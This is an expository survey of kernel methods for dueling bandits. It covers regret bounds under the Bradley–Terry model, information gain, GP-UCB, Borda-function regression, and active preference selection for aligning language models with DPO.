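# Kernel Methods for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons: Regret Bounds and When They Help

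## Comparisons, bandits and kernels

A dueling bandit is a sequential decision problem in which a learner picks two options in each round and finds out only which one a person prefers. The learner has to find the best option while showing as few poor ones as it can. Kernel methods extend the problem to sets of options too large to try one by one. They assume that an option's value varies smoothly, in a sense fixed in advance by the choice of kernel. Most of the theory consists of regret bounds, which are guarantees on how much value the learner can lose during the search.

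Restaurant recommendation is a typical case. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) tested this on reviews from the Yelp Open Dataset, filtered to 275 restaurants, 20 users and 2,563 reviews. A text-embedding model turned each restaurant's reviews into a vector of 32 numbers, and a user's rating, from one to five stars, stood in for the hidden value. The learner had to find the user's favourite restaurant by asking only which of two restaurants the user preferred.

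### The protocol and its losses

In round $t = 1, \dots, T$ the learner chooses two actions $x_t$ and $x_t'$ from a set $\mathcal{X}$ and receives a single bit: 1 if the person prefers $x_t$, 0 if the person prefers $x_t'$. (Bandit papers call an option an action or an arm.) People do not answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the theory needs a model of the noise, and the work on kernels mostly uses the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes a hidden utility function $f$ that gives each action its value, and sets

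$$P(x \succ x') = s\big(f(x) - f(x')\big), \qquad s(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The link function $s$, here the sigmoid, turns a utility difference into a probability of preference. If a restaurant's utility is its star rating, a five-star restaurant beats a four-star one with probability $s(1) = 0.73$ and a one-star restaurant with probability $s(4) = 0.98$. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5. One way to derive the formula is to assume that the person perceives each utility with an independent Gumbel error and names whichever looks larger. The difference of the two errors then has a logistic distribution, whose distribution function is the sigmoid. The model depends only on differences of $f$, so adding a constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, and no number of comparisons can recover the absolute level.

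Write $x^*$ for the action with the highest utility. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give the two usual ways of charging the learner for a round. Let $\Delta(x) = f(x^*) - f(x)$ be the shortfall of an action. Average regret counts both of the actions on show:

$$R_T = \frac12 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \Delta(x_t) + \Delta(x_t') \big).$$

Weak regret counts only the smaller of the two shortfalls. If the favourite has five stars and the learner shows a four-star and a two-star restaurant, the round adds 2 to average regret and 1 to weak regret. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, and it suits a person who takes the better of two offers. Under average regret, a round adds nothing only if both actions are as good as the best. A duel between an action and itself gives no information, so the learner can stop adding to its average regret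 only by showing pairs from which it has almost nothing left to learn. Most theorems concern average regret, and "regret" without a qualifier usually means average regret. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per round goes to zero.

Kayal and colleagues measure the same loss in win probabilities instead of utilities. The regret of a round is then the average of $P(x^* \succ x_t) - \tfrac12$ and $P(x^* \succ x_t') - \tfrac12$. The two measures agree up to constants. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25. On a five-star scale, where utilities differ by at most 4, its average slope from a tie to the largest gap is 0.12, so regret in probabilities is between 0.12 and 0.25 times regret in utilities. The lower factor shrinks as the range of utilities widens.

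Sometimes only the final recommendation matters, not the options shown during the search. The learner then names one action $\hat{x}_T$ after $T$ comparisons, and its simple regret is the shortfall of that action, $f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}_T)$ in utilities or $P(x^* \succ \hat{x}_T) - \tfrac12$ in probabilities. The sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to bring simple regret below a target $\epsilon$. A bound on average regret also gives a bound on simple regret, because an action drawn at random from the $2T$ shown has an expected simple regret of exactly $R_T / T$.

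### Why learning each pair separately fails

Early work on dueling bandits, from Yue and Joachims (2009) onwards, mostly treated a small, finite set of arms and a table of win probabilities for each pair. For 275 restaurants, that table has 37,675 entries. Estimating even one entry can take many comparisons. If one restaurant beats another 55% of the time, it takes about 600 repetitions before Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the majority answer is wrong with probability at most 5%.

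The better algorithms for finite sets run tournaments or noisy sorts and skip most of the pairs in the table. But the learner knows nothing about a restaurant until that restaurant has appeared in a duel, and results for one ramen bar do not carry over to the one next door. Kayal and colleagues point out that the regret of such methods can grow without limit as the number of arms grows. On a continuous set, such as all mixtures of three ingredients, these methods can never try every option even once.

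The remedy is to assume that similar actions have similar utilities, but it is difficult to decide how much to assume. Kernels allow assumptions between two extremes, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) discuss in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* for a learner that sees noisy numerical values. One extreme is a linear utility, which is often too rigid. The other is Lipschitz continuity alone, which only limits how steeply the utility can change. This assumption is so loose that regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions. For 32-dimensional restaurant vectors that is $T^{33/34}$, hardly better than no learning at all.

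### Kernels and the functions they allow

A kernel $k(x, x')$ is a function that states how similar two actions are, and so how far evidence about one carries over to the other. It has to be symmetric and positive definite, meaning that the matrix of its values on any finite set of actions has no negative eigenvalue. Fixing one argument gives a function $k(\cdot, x)$ centred on the action $x$. Weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of the kernel, or RKHS. The space has an inner product with the reproducing property

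$$\langle f, k(\cdot, x) \rangle = f(x),$$

and the norm $\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\langle f, f \rangle}$ measures how complex $f$ is for the chosen kernel. The standard assumption is that the true utility function lies in the RKHS with $\|f\|_k \le B$ for a known norm bound $B$, and that $k(x,x) \le 1$.

The reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality together show how this assumption shares evidence:

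$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le B \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

When two actions are nearly identical under the kernel, the square root is nearly zero, so their utilities cannot differ by much. An answer about one restaurant therefore narrows the plausible values of every similar restaurant.

Mercer's theorem gives a second view of the norm. Under mild conditions the kernel splits into a sum

$$k(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \rho_m \, \varphi_m(x) \, \varphi_m(x'),$$

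with positive eigenvalues $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$ and eigenfunctions $\varphi_m$, which for the usual smooth kernels oscillate faster as $m$ grows. A function in the space has the form $f = \sum_m w_m \sqrt{\rho_m}\, \varphi_m$, with $\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_m w_m^2$. To give the component $\varphi_m$ an amplitude $a$ therefore adds $a^2/\rho_m$ to the squared norm. Wiggles with small eigenvalues are expensive, and a function that stays within the budget $B$ can contain only a little of them.

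Three kernels account for most of the theory.

The linear kernel is $k(x,x') = x^\top x'$. Its RKHS contains only linear functions, so utility rises steadily in one direction and the best action is always on the boundary of the action set. The model cannot represent a diner who likes medium-hot food best unless someone adds a suitable coordinate by hand.

The squared exponential kernel is $k(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2 / 2l^2)$, where the lengthscale $l$ sets the distance over which evidence about one action informs estimates of others. Its functions can have many peaks but no kinks, because they have derivatives of every order. Under this kernel, the inequality above limits the difference between the function's values at two actions a tenth of a lengthscale apart to about $0.1B$. At a full lengthscale the limit is $0.89B$, which is nearly no restriction.

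The Matérn kernel has an additional parameter, the smoothness $\nu$. With $r = \sqrt{2\nu}\,\|x - x'\|/l$ it reads

$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{\Gamma(\nu)\,2^{\nu-1}} \, r^{\nu} K_\nu(r),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $K_\nu$ a modified Bessel function. For $\nu = 1/2$ the formula collapses to $e^{-\|x-x'\|/l}$, and as $\nu$ grows the kernel approaches the squared exponential. Its RKHS matches a Sobolev space of order $\nu + d/2$, as Wang and Zhang (2023), in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*, recall; roughly, its members have that many square-integrable derivatives. Such functions can hide narrow local peaks. At a fixed norm, a bump of width $h$ can have a height proportional to $h^\nu$, so a small $\nu$ permits tall thin spikes that a learner may easily miss.

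Kayal and colleagues call membership in a known RKHS a very general assumption, because the spaces of common kernels can approximate almost any continuous function on a closed and bounded set. That argument doesn't account for the norm. A close approximation to a jagged utility function may need a very large norm bound $B$, and the guarantees depend directly on $B$.

### Kernel ridge regression on three ratings

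Suppose for a moment that the person does give numbers, $o_i = f(x_i) + \text{noise}$. Kernel ridge regression picks the function $g$ in the RKHS that minimises $\sum_i (g(x_i) - o_i)^2 + \lambda \|g\|_k^2$, a compromise between fitting the data and staying simple. The answer has a closed form, and a measure of uncertainty comes with it:

$$\hat{f}_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} o_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

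Here $k_t(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the $t$ actions tried so far, $K_t$ is the matrix of similarities among those actions, and $o_t$ is the list of ratings. The same formulas give the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process after $t$ observations. A Gaussian process (the "GP" in many algorithm names) is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

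Take restaurants on a line from mild to hot food, a squared exponential kernel with $l = 1$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. A user rates three of them relative to an average meal: $+1$ at position 0, $+0.5$ at position 1 and $-1$ at position 3. The similarities are 0.61 between positions 0 and 1, 0.14 between 1 and 3, and 0.01 between 0 and 3. Solving the linear system gives

$$\hat{f}_3(x) = 0.87\,k(x,0) + 0.09\,k(x,1) - 0.93\,k(x,3),$$

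a function of norm 1.30. Its values at one rated and three unrated positions are these:

| Position | Prediction | Uncertainty $\sigma_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rated $+1$) | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 2 | −0.39 | 0.61 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

The penalty pulls the prediction at position 0 slightly below the rating. Nobody has rated position 0.5, but its prediction is as certain as the one at position 0 because it lies between two rated neighbours. Position 6 is too far away for the ratings to affect it, so its prediction stays at the prior guess of about zero, with full uncertainty. The formula for $\sigma_t$ does not include the ratings, so the uncertainty depends only on which positions the learner asked about. Several algorithms exploit this property.

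When the data are comparisons instead of ratings, the prediction no longer has a closed form, so the learner minimizes a logistic loss numerically. It can measure uncertainty with the dueling kernel, a kernel on pairs of actions whose functions are utility differences.

### Information gain

How quickly can a learner run out of things to find out? The theory answers with the maximum information gain,

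$$\gamma_T = \frac12 \max_{x_1, \dots, x_T} \log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\lambda} K_T\right),$$

the most that $T$ observations can reveal about $f$ under the Gaussian process model. (Some authors leave out the factor one half.) In the example the three ratings yield 3.41. Three restaurants with no similarity at all would yield 3.60, and three visits to the same restaurant only 1.72. Repeating a question, or asking a similar one, brings in less. Srinivas and colleagues make the link to uncertainty exact by rewriting the information gain of any sequence of queries as $\frac12 \sum_t \log(1 + \sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)/\lambda)$. A small $\gamma_T$ therefore means that the learner cannot stay surprised for long, wherever it asks.

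The growth of $\gamma_T$ depends on how fast the Mercer eigenvalues shrink. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, keep the first $D$ eigenfunctions and treat the rest as a remainder. The part they keep behaves like a $D$-dimensional linear problem and contributes about $D \log T$. The remainder contributes at most a constant times $T$ times the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Choosing $D$ to balance the two contributions gives the growth rate.

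| Kernel | Eigenvalues $\rho_m$ | Growth of $\gamma_T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | at most $d$ above zero | $d \log T$ |
| Squared exponential | $\exp(-m^{1/d})$ | $\log^{d+1} T$ |
| Matérn | $m^{-(2\nu+d)/d}$ | $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, up to logarithms |

Vakili and colleagues assume in their proof that the eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, write that to their knowledge nobody has verified this for the Matérn or the squared exponential kernel. Their proof does not need this assumption. It confirms the Matérn rate with no logarithmic factor and lowers the squared exponential rate slightly, to $\log^{d+1} T / (\log\log T)^d$.

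These rates are asymptotic and leave out constants, which can matter more than the exponents at realistic budgets. In two dimensions with $\nu = 2.5$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the squared exponential term $\log^3 T$ equals 781 and the Matérn term $T^{2/7}$ equals 14, even though the squared exponential class is smaller.

### The benchmark from numerical feedback

Comparisons carry less information than numbers, so the natural yardstick for a dueling algorithm is the regret that a learner achieves when it picks one action per round and sees a noisy value of $f$. The best-known method is GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues introduced. In each round it picks the action with the largest optimistic value,

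$$x_t = \arg\max_x \; \hat{f}_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t \, \sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the width of the confidence interval. Among the four positions in the rating example, $\beta = 1$ sends the learner back to position 0, with a score of 1.21, and $\beta = 2$ sends it to the unexplored position 6, with a score of 1.99.

The regret proof assumes that $f(x)$ lies within $\beta_t \sigma_{t-1}(x)$ of the prediction for all $x$ and $t$. The chosen action then has an optimistic value of at least $f(x^*)$, and its true value is at most $2\beta_t \sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$ below that optimistic value, so the regret in round $t$ is at most $2\beta_t \sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. Summing over rounds and applying Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the total regret by $2\beta_T \sqrt{T \sum_t \sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}$. The sum of squared uncertainties is at most a constant times $\gamma_T$, so regret is of order $\beta_T \sqrt{\gamma_T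 T}$. The confidence width known to be valid for any function with norm at most $B$ is of order $B + \sqrt{\gamma_T}$, and substituting it for $\beta_T$ gives the classical bound of $\gamma_T \sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors.

For rough functions, this bound can be uninformative. With the Matérn rate for $\gamma_T$, it grows more slowly than $T$ only if $2\nu > d$. In 32 dimensions with $\nu = 2.5$, $2\nu$ is only 5, so the bound does not guarantee sublinear regret.

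The width has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ because the learner chooses each query based on earlier answers, which makes the queries depend on the noise. If the queries are fixed in advance, the width needs to grow only logarithmically. Valko and colleagues (2013) used this in SupKernelUCB, which sorts its observations into batches that keep the queries independent of the noise, and achieved regret of $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ up to logarithmic factors. Several later algorithms reach the same rate by eliminating actions in batches, shrinking the domain or designing experiments in advance.

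Recent work has partly settled whether plain GP-UCB could do as well under a better proof. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) obtains sublinear regret for Matérn kernels by matching the strength of the regularisation to the smoothness of the kernel. Wang and Zhang give the resulting rate as $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$, the best known for the algorithm, and prove that GP-UCB with this tuning cannot reach the optimal rate for any $\nu$. In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) construct a kernel and an adaptive sequence of queries for which the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ in the confidence width is necessary, so no confidence interval that holds for every kernel can avoid it. It is still unknown whether the factor is necessary for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels.

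The rate $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ is nearly optimal. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, prove that for every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set, any algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{\gamma_T T / \log T}$ on some function. A rough count shows why for Matérn kernels. Suppose the maximum is in one of $h^{-d}$ separate bumps of width $h$ and height $h^\nu$. Detecting a bump of that height takes about $h^{-2\nu}$ noisy samples, so searching them all takes $T \approx h^{-(2\nu+d)}$ rounds. Each round adds about $h^\nu$ to the regret, for a total of about $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$, which is $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ with the Matérn rate for $\gamma_T$ substituted. In two dimensions with $\nu = 2.5$, the exponent is 0.64, compared with 0.79 for the classical GP-UCB bound and 0.72 for the bound with matched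 regularisation.

The results above concern the worst function with norm at most $B$. Other papers assume that $f$ is drawn at random from the Gaussian process and obtain smaller regret. Under this assumption, GP-UCB achieves regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, according to *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025). Neither kind of guarantee implies the other, because for the usual infinite-dimensional kernels, a function drawn from the process is too rough to belong to the RKHS and has infinite norm with probability one.

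### Near-certain answers and the constant kappa

Comparisons add a difficulty that numerical feedback does not have. The learner can estimate a win probability from the answers, but it needs the utility difference behind it, and to convert an error in the one into an error in the other it has to divide by the slope of the sigmoid. The curvature constant records the worst case over all pairs:

$$\kappa = \max_{x, x'} \frac{1}{s'\big(f(x) - f(x')\big)}.$$

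Since $s'(u) = s(u)(1 - s(u))$, the quantity inside the maximum equals $e^u + 2 + e^{-u}$ at a difference of $u$, which is 4 at a tie. On the five-star scale, where differences reach 4, $\kappa$ is 56.6. If utilities fill the interval $[-5, 5]$, the largest difference is 10 and $\kappa$ is 22,028. In general, if utilities span $[-S, S]$, $\kappa$ is of order $e^{2S}$. The norm bound $B$ also limits $\kappa$, because $|f(x)| \le B$ whenever $k(x,x) \le 1$.

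The number is large because a duel between very unequal actions provides little information about the size of the difference. At a difference of 10, the worse action wins about once in 22,000 duels, so a learner who sees a thousand straight wins cannot tell a difference of 10 from one of 12. An error of 0.00005 in the estimated win probability can lower the inferred difference from 10 to about 9.3, while near a tie the same error changes it by only 0.0002. One duel between equals provides as much Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about a parameter, as about 5,500 duels at a difference of 10.

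A successful learner soon compares mostly good actions, whose utilities are close together, so the worst case should matter mainly in the early rounds. Proofs that apply $\kappa$ to every round do not use this fact. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list several algorithms for linear utilities, including those of Saha (2021) and Bengs and colleagues (2022), with regret bounds of order $\kappa d \sqrt{T}$. With $d = 32$ coordinates and utilities in $[-5, 5]$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, such a bound drops below the trivial limit of $10T$ only after about five billion comparisons.

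## Kernel regression on win rates

Kernel ridge regression takes numerical observations, but a duel reveals only which action won. The first kernel methods with guarantees for comparisons code a win as 1 and a loss as 0, treat that number as a noisy measurement, and apply the formulas for ratings unchanged. This works only if the number measures a function of a single action, and an action's win rate is such a function only when the opponent is fixed. For example, a four-star restaurant beats a one-star restaurant 95% of the time but a five-star restaurant only 27% of the time.

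### The Borda function

Xu, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits*, solve this by drawing the opponent at random. Their Borda function is the probability that an action beats an opponent $X$ drawn uniformly from all actions. Under the Bradley–Terry model it equals

$$b(x) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[ s\big(f(x) - f(X)\big) \big].$$

A higher utility raises the chance of beating every opponent, so $b$ and $f$ rank the actions identically and have the same maximiser. Here are the values for three restaurants with utilities of 5, 4 and 1 stars:

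| Restaurant | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 stars) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| B (4 stars) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| C (1 star) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

To estimate the value for A, the learner shows A next to an opponent picked at random from the three restaurants, A itself included, and records a 1 if the person picks A and a 0 otherwise. The expected value of each record, over the random opponent and the person's inconsistency, is $b(A) = 0.74$. Each record is therefore $b(A)$ plus noise with mean zero, as ordinary kernel regression requires. After 100 duels, the average record has a standard error of 0.04, and the kernel lets these records also inform the estimates for restaurants similar to A.

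The learner still has to convert win rates back into utilities. Xu and colleagues assume a constant $L_1$ such that $f(x^*) - f(x) \le L_1 \big(b(x^*) - b(x)\big)$ for every action. In the table, $L_1$ is 7.3 because C is 4 stars below A in utility and 0.55 below A in win rate. The curvature constant $\kappa$ is always a valid choice for $L_1$, but a much smaller value often suffices. If the actions' utilities are spread evenly over $[-5, 5]$, $\kappa$ is 22,028 but $L_1$ is only 20, because some of a good action's random opponents are also good, and those duels are informative.

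Xu and colleagues study dueling-choice bandits, in which the learner can request either a direct noisy reading of $f$ or a duel, which uses less of its budget. When both depend on the same $f$, their algorithm COMP-GP-UCB uses only duels and runs GP-UCB on the Borda function. After $n$ duels, the best action shown so far has a shortfall of order $\gamma_n/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate that GP-UCB achieves with $n$ direct readings. When the duels follow a slightly different function, such as an expert's guess about an experiment, the algorithm uses them to rule out regions and takes direct readings in the regions that remain. On a two-dimensional test function, it beat GP-UCB at every ratio of reading budget to duel budget tried, except when the two were equal. For problems with duels alone, methods that fit the utility through the likelihood of the duel outcomes have since replaced this early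 work.

### A second norm assumption

Confidence intervals for kernel regression hold for functions in the RKHS with norm at most $B$. The regression now estimates the Borda function $b$, so $b$ must satisfy this condition, which the usual assumption about $f$ does not guarantee. The Borda function passes $f$ through an S-shaped curve, so with a linear kernel and a continuous range of actions, $b$ is never linear and lies outside the RKHS.

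The squared exponential kernel fails in an even simpler case, when $f$ is zero everywhere and so has norm zero. Every duel is then a coin flip and $b$ equals one half everywhere, but on a continuous region this kernel's RKHS contains no constant function other than zero. Subtracting one half from every outcome fixes this case, though not the linear one. With a Matérn kernel, $b$ stays in the RKHS because that space is a Sobolev space, closed under smooth transformations on well-behaved bounded regions. The norm of $b$ can still be larger than that of $f$.

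In *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023) assume that both norms are at most $B$, and admit that this is not ideal. Their problem includes contexts, the situations in which choices arise, such as a search query or a prompt. They also compared the two norms numerically, drawing 1,000 random utility functions for each of six combinations of context and action dimensions. With no context and a one-dimensional action, the Borda function had the smaller norm in only 16% of the draws, and its norm was larger by 6.3 on average. Adding one context dimension raised the share to 89%, and in the four larger settings it was 100%.

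These figures suggest that the norm of $b$ is not too large in higher dimensions, but they do not show that $b$ belongs to the RKHS. Mehta and colleagues estimated each norm by regularised regression on 1,000 points, which gives a finite number for any bounded function, including functions outside the RKHS.

### Choosing the context and the action

Mehta and colleagues consider a labelling phase followed by deployment. In each round of labelling, the learner chooses a context $c_t$ and two actions. At the end, it produces a policy $\hat{\pi}$ that assigns an action to every context. The learner is judged only on this policy's shortfall in the worst context.

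Their algorithm, Borda-AE, computes a prediction $\hat{b}_t(c,x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(c,x)$ by kernel ridge regression on the wins and losses. From these it forms an upper bound $U_t = \hat{b}_t + \beta_t \sigma_t$ and a lower bound $L_t = \hat{b}_t - \beta_t \sigma_t$. Each round then has three steps:

1. Choose the context with the largest difference $\max_x U_t(c,x) - \max_x L_t(c,x)$, where the value of the best action is least certain.
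2. Choose as first action the one with the highest upper bound in that context.
3. Draw the second action uniformly at random.

After $T$ rounds the policy picks, in each context, the action with the highest lower bound found in any round.

The guarantee follows from the way the learner chooses contexts. If the intervals are valid, the policy's shortfall in $b$ in any context is at most the difference in step 1 for that context, in any round. The chosen context has the largest difference, and that difference is at most the width of the interval for the chosen action, $2\beta_t\sigma_t(c_t,x_t)$. The final error is therefore no larger than the average width over all rounds. The argument used for GP-UCB bounds that average, and $L_1$ converts the result into utilities. Up to logarithmic factors,

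$$\max_c \Big( \max_x f(c,x) - f\big(c, \hat{\pi}(c)\big) \Big) \;\lesssim\; \frac{L_1}{\sqrt{T}} \big( B\sqrt{\gamma_T} + \gamma_T \big).$$

(The published theorem has $B$ instead of $B\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, but the last steps of its proof give the expression above.) Here $\gamma_T$ covers contexts and actions together, so three context coordinates and three action coordinates count as six dimensions. The bound of $d \log T/\sqrt{T}$ that Mehta and colleagues derive for the linear kernel is hard to use because a linear utility with a sigmoid link violates the assumption on $b$.

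In simulations with one-dimensional contexts and actions, Borda-AE started from 25 random duels and continued to 500. Over ten random utility functions, its regret in both the median and worst contexts was lower than that of uniform sampling and of a version that chose the first action optimistically but the context at random. The simulations support the rule for choosing contexts, but they do not test regression on raw outcomes, because they used a Gaussian process classifier with a Bernoulli likelihood instead of the theorem's ridge regression.

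### The cost of the random opponent

Mehta and colleagues do not count regret for the options shown during labelling. If the person cares about those options, the random opponent is a problem. In the three-restaurant example, a random opponent is on average 1.67 stars worse than the best restaurant, which adds 0.83 to average regret in every round, however much the learner already knows. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) objects that the analysis controls only one member of each pair, and that the other makes total regret grow linearly.

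Weak regret avoids this problem because, without contexts, choosing the first action optimistically is enough to keep it at order $L_1 \gamma_T \sqrt{T}$ for a fixed $B$. When regret counts both actions, the learner can also explore for $n$ rounds and then show its recommended action twice in each remaining round. Choosing $n$ to balance the regret from the two phases gives a total of about $(\gamma_T T)^{2/3}$. The lower bound for regret measured in Borda scores also grows as $T^{2/3}$. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proves this for arbitrary preference tables, and *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves it for generalized linear models.

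Random opponents can also waste comparisons. Suppose two good answers to a prompt have utilities 5 and 4, and nearly every other string of words has utility −5. The two answers then win 99.995% and 99.988% of their duels against random opponents. The learner needs about 110,000 duels per answer before the difference between these rates reaches two standard errors. If it compares the two answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 duels are enough. Mehta and colleagues call the Borda function "a blunt tool" for this reason, and note that uniformly chosen text is likely to be gibberish.

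### The follow-up on language models

The follow-up, *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023), replaces the uniform opponent with answers sampled from the language model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers but before preference training. A random opponent is then at least plausible text. The paper's method, AE-Borda-DPO, selects data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate utility model.

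The method also does without ridge regression. It measures uncertainty by dropout, running the network several times with random units switched off and recording how much the probabilities vary. From each batch of 96 prompts, it keeps the 32 with the largest difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound, and collects preferences on those.

The experiments cover eight pairings of a model (GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3-8B) with a dataset. Two of the datasets already existed, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dialogues and the Stanford Human Preferences collection of Reddit comments. The other two are new and contain 28,000 instructions for writing haikus and 217,000 questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!, respectively. The baseline, Uniform-DPO, selects prompts and answers at random. GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences during training. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's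 answers with the supervised model's, with each pair shown in both orders, to measure how often the trained model won.

Mehta and colleagues report improvements of over 13% relative to baselines under a limited feedback budget, with the clearest advantage late in training. They call the results somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run only a few random seeds. On the quiz questions, the win rate hardly changed. The training data for those questions ranked a correct answer above abstaining, and abstaining above a wrong answer. AE-Borda-DPO learned to abstain more often than the baseline when it would have been wrong, although both abstained rarely.

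These results are modest evidence for choosing prompts by uncertainty. They provide little evidence about kernel regression, because the method no longer uses a kernel and the theorem does not cover dropout. Humans did not supply the training labels or judge the results, so the experiments do not show how the method performs when human judgments are inconsistent.

Later work has also moved on from this method. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible utility function at random and acts as if it were true, and reports better results than recent active-exploration methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das and colleagues (2025) ask about the most uncertain contexts. They prove a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt{T}$ on the policy's error, and their algorithm matches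 it up to a logarithmic factor and a constant for the non-linearity of the link function.

### Regression on utility differences

A learner can keep ordinary regression without random opponents if the feedback measures the difference between the two actions on show. Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, assume feedback of the form

$$d_t = f(x_t) - f(x_t') + \text{noise},$$

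where the noise has mean zero and light tails. They came to it from a problem with biased instruments. The detector of a free-electron laser, for example, needs recalibration as the signal grows, which shifts every reading by an unknown amount. Two readings taken in random order and subtracted give an unbiased measurement of the difference, provided that neither action affects the shift.

Kernel ridge regression on these differences estimates $f$ up to a constant, together with the uncertainty of any difference. The first action is greedy: it is $\hat{x}_t$, the maximiser of the current estimate. Let $m_t$ be the largest amount by which $\hat{x}_t$ could still plausibly fall short of the best action. For any other action $x$, the estimated shortfall $\hat{\Delta}_t(x)$ is $m_t$ plus the predicted difference between $\hat{x}_t$ and $x$. A duel between $\hat{x}_t$ and $x$ would bring information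 $I_t(x)$, which is large when their difference is uncertain. The algorithm picks the second action $x$ and a probability $p$ to minimise

$$\frac{\big( (1-p)\, m_t + p\, \hat{\Delta}_t(x) \big)^2}{p \, I_t(x)},$$

the squared expected loss per unit of information. With probability $p$ it runs the duel. Otherwise it shows $\hat{x}_t$ twice and learns nothing. If the greedy action could be 0.2 worse than the best and the challenger 1.0 worse, the best value of $p$ is 0.25, so the learner runs that duel in one round out of four. As $m_t$ shrinks, poor challengers appear less often. This is how the method avoids the permanent cost of a random opponent.

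The worst-case bound includes the regret of both actions in each duel and is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, the classical rate for GP-UCB. For a finite set with a unique best action, Kirschner and Krause also prove a bound of order $\gamma_T^2/\Delta_{\min}$ up to logarithms, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best and second-best utility. For the squared exponential kernel, this bound grows as a power of $\log T$, because the learner no longer needs to run duels once it has separated the best action from all others. A continuous set usually has no such gap, so only the worst-case bound applies.

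The algorithm also needs less computation than its predecessor. For a finite set of actions, the number of steps needed to find a pair is proportional to the number of actions. In the earlier version, it was proportional to the fourth power of that number, or about 5.7 billion steps per round for 275 restaurants. On a two-dimensional test function whose readings drifted without limit, the version with two readings kept its regret low, while GP-UCB's regret grew linearly. When the simulated instrument only recalibrated itself, GP-UCB did about as well as the version with two readings.

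Kirschner and Krause state that their feedback model includes binary answers. That is true if the probability of winning is a linear function of the utility difference, but in the Bradley–Terry model it is a sigmoid, which is not linear. In the restaurant example, with a win coded as $+1$ and a loss as $-1$, the expected outcome is 0.46 for A against B, 0.91 for B against C, and 0.96 for A against C. If these were differences of some function, the third would be the sum of the first two, 1.37. The regret bounds therefore do not carry over to Bradley–Terry answers, and none of the experiments used binary outcomes.

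### When raw outcomes are good enough

Regression on Borda outcomes gives a closed-form estimate and can use existing confidence intervals for numerical feedback. It also does not require the learner to know the link function. The Borda function exists even when preferences are cyclic, as Xu and colleagues point out, but its maximiser then depends on which opponents are in the set.

Kernel regression on win rates wastes data. A binary outcome with win probability $s$ has variance $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.018 at a difference of four stars, but ridge regression gives both outcomes the same weight. Kirschner and Krause acknowledge that their method does not exploit this difference in variance. Borda regression wastes even more because its formulas leave out the opponent's identity. For restaurant A, the outcomes have a variance of 0.19, and a fifth of that comes from changes of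 opponent that the learner could have taken into account.

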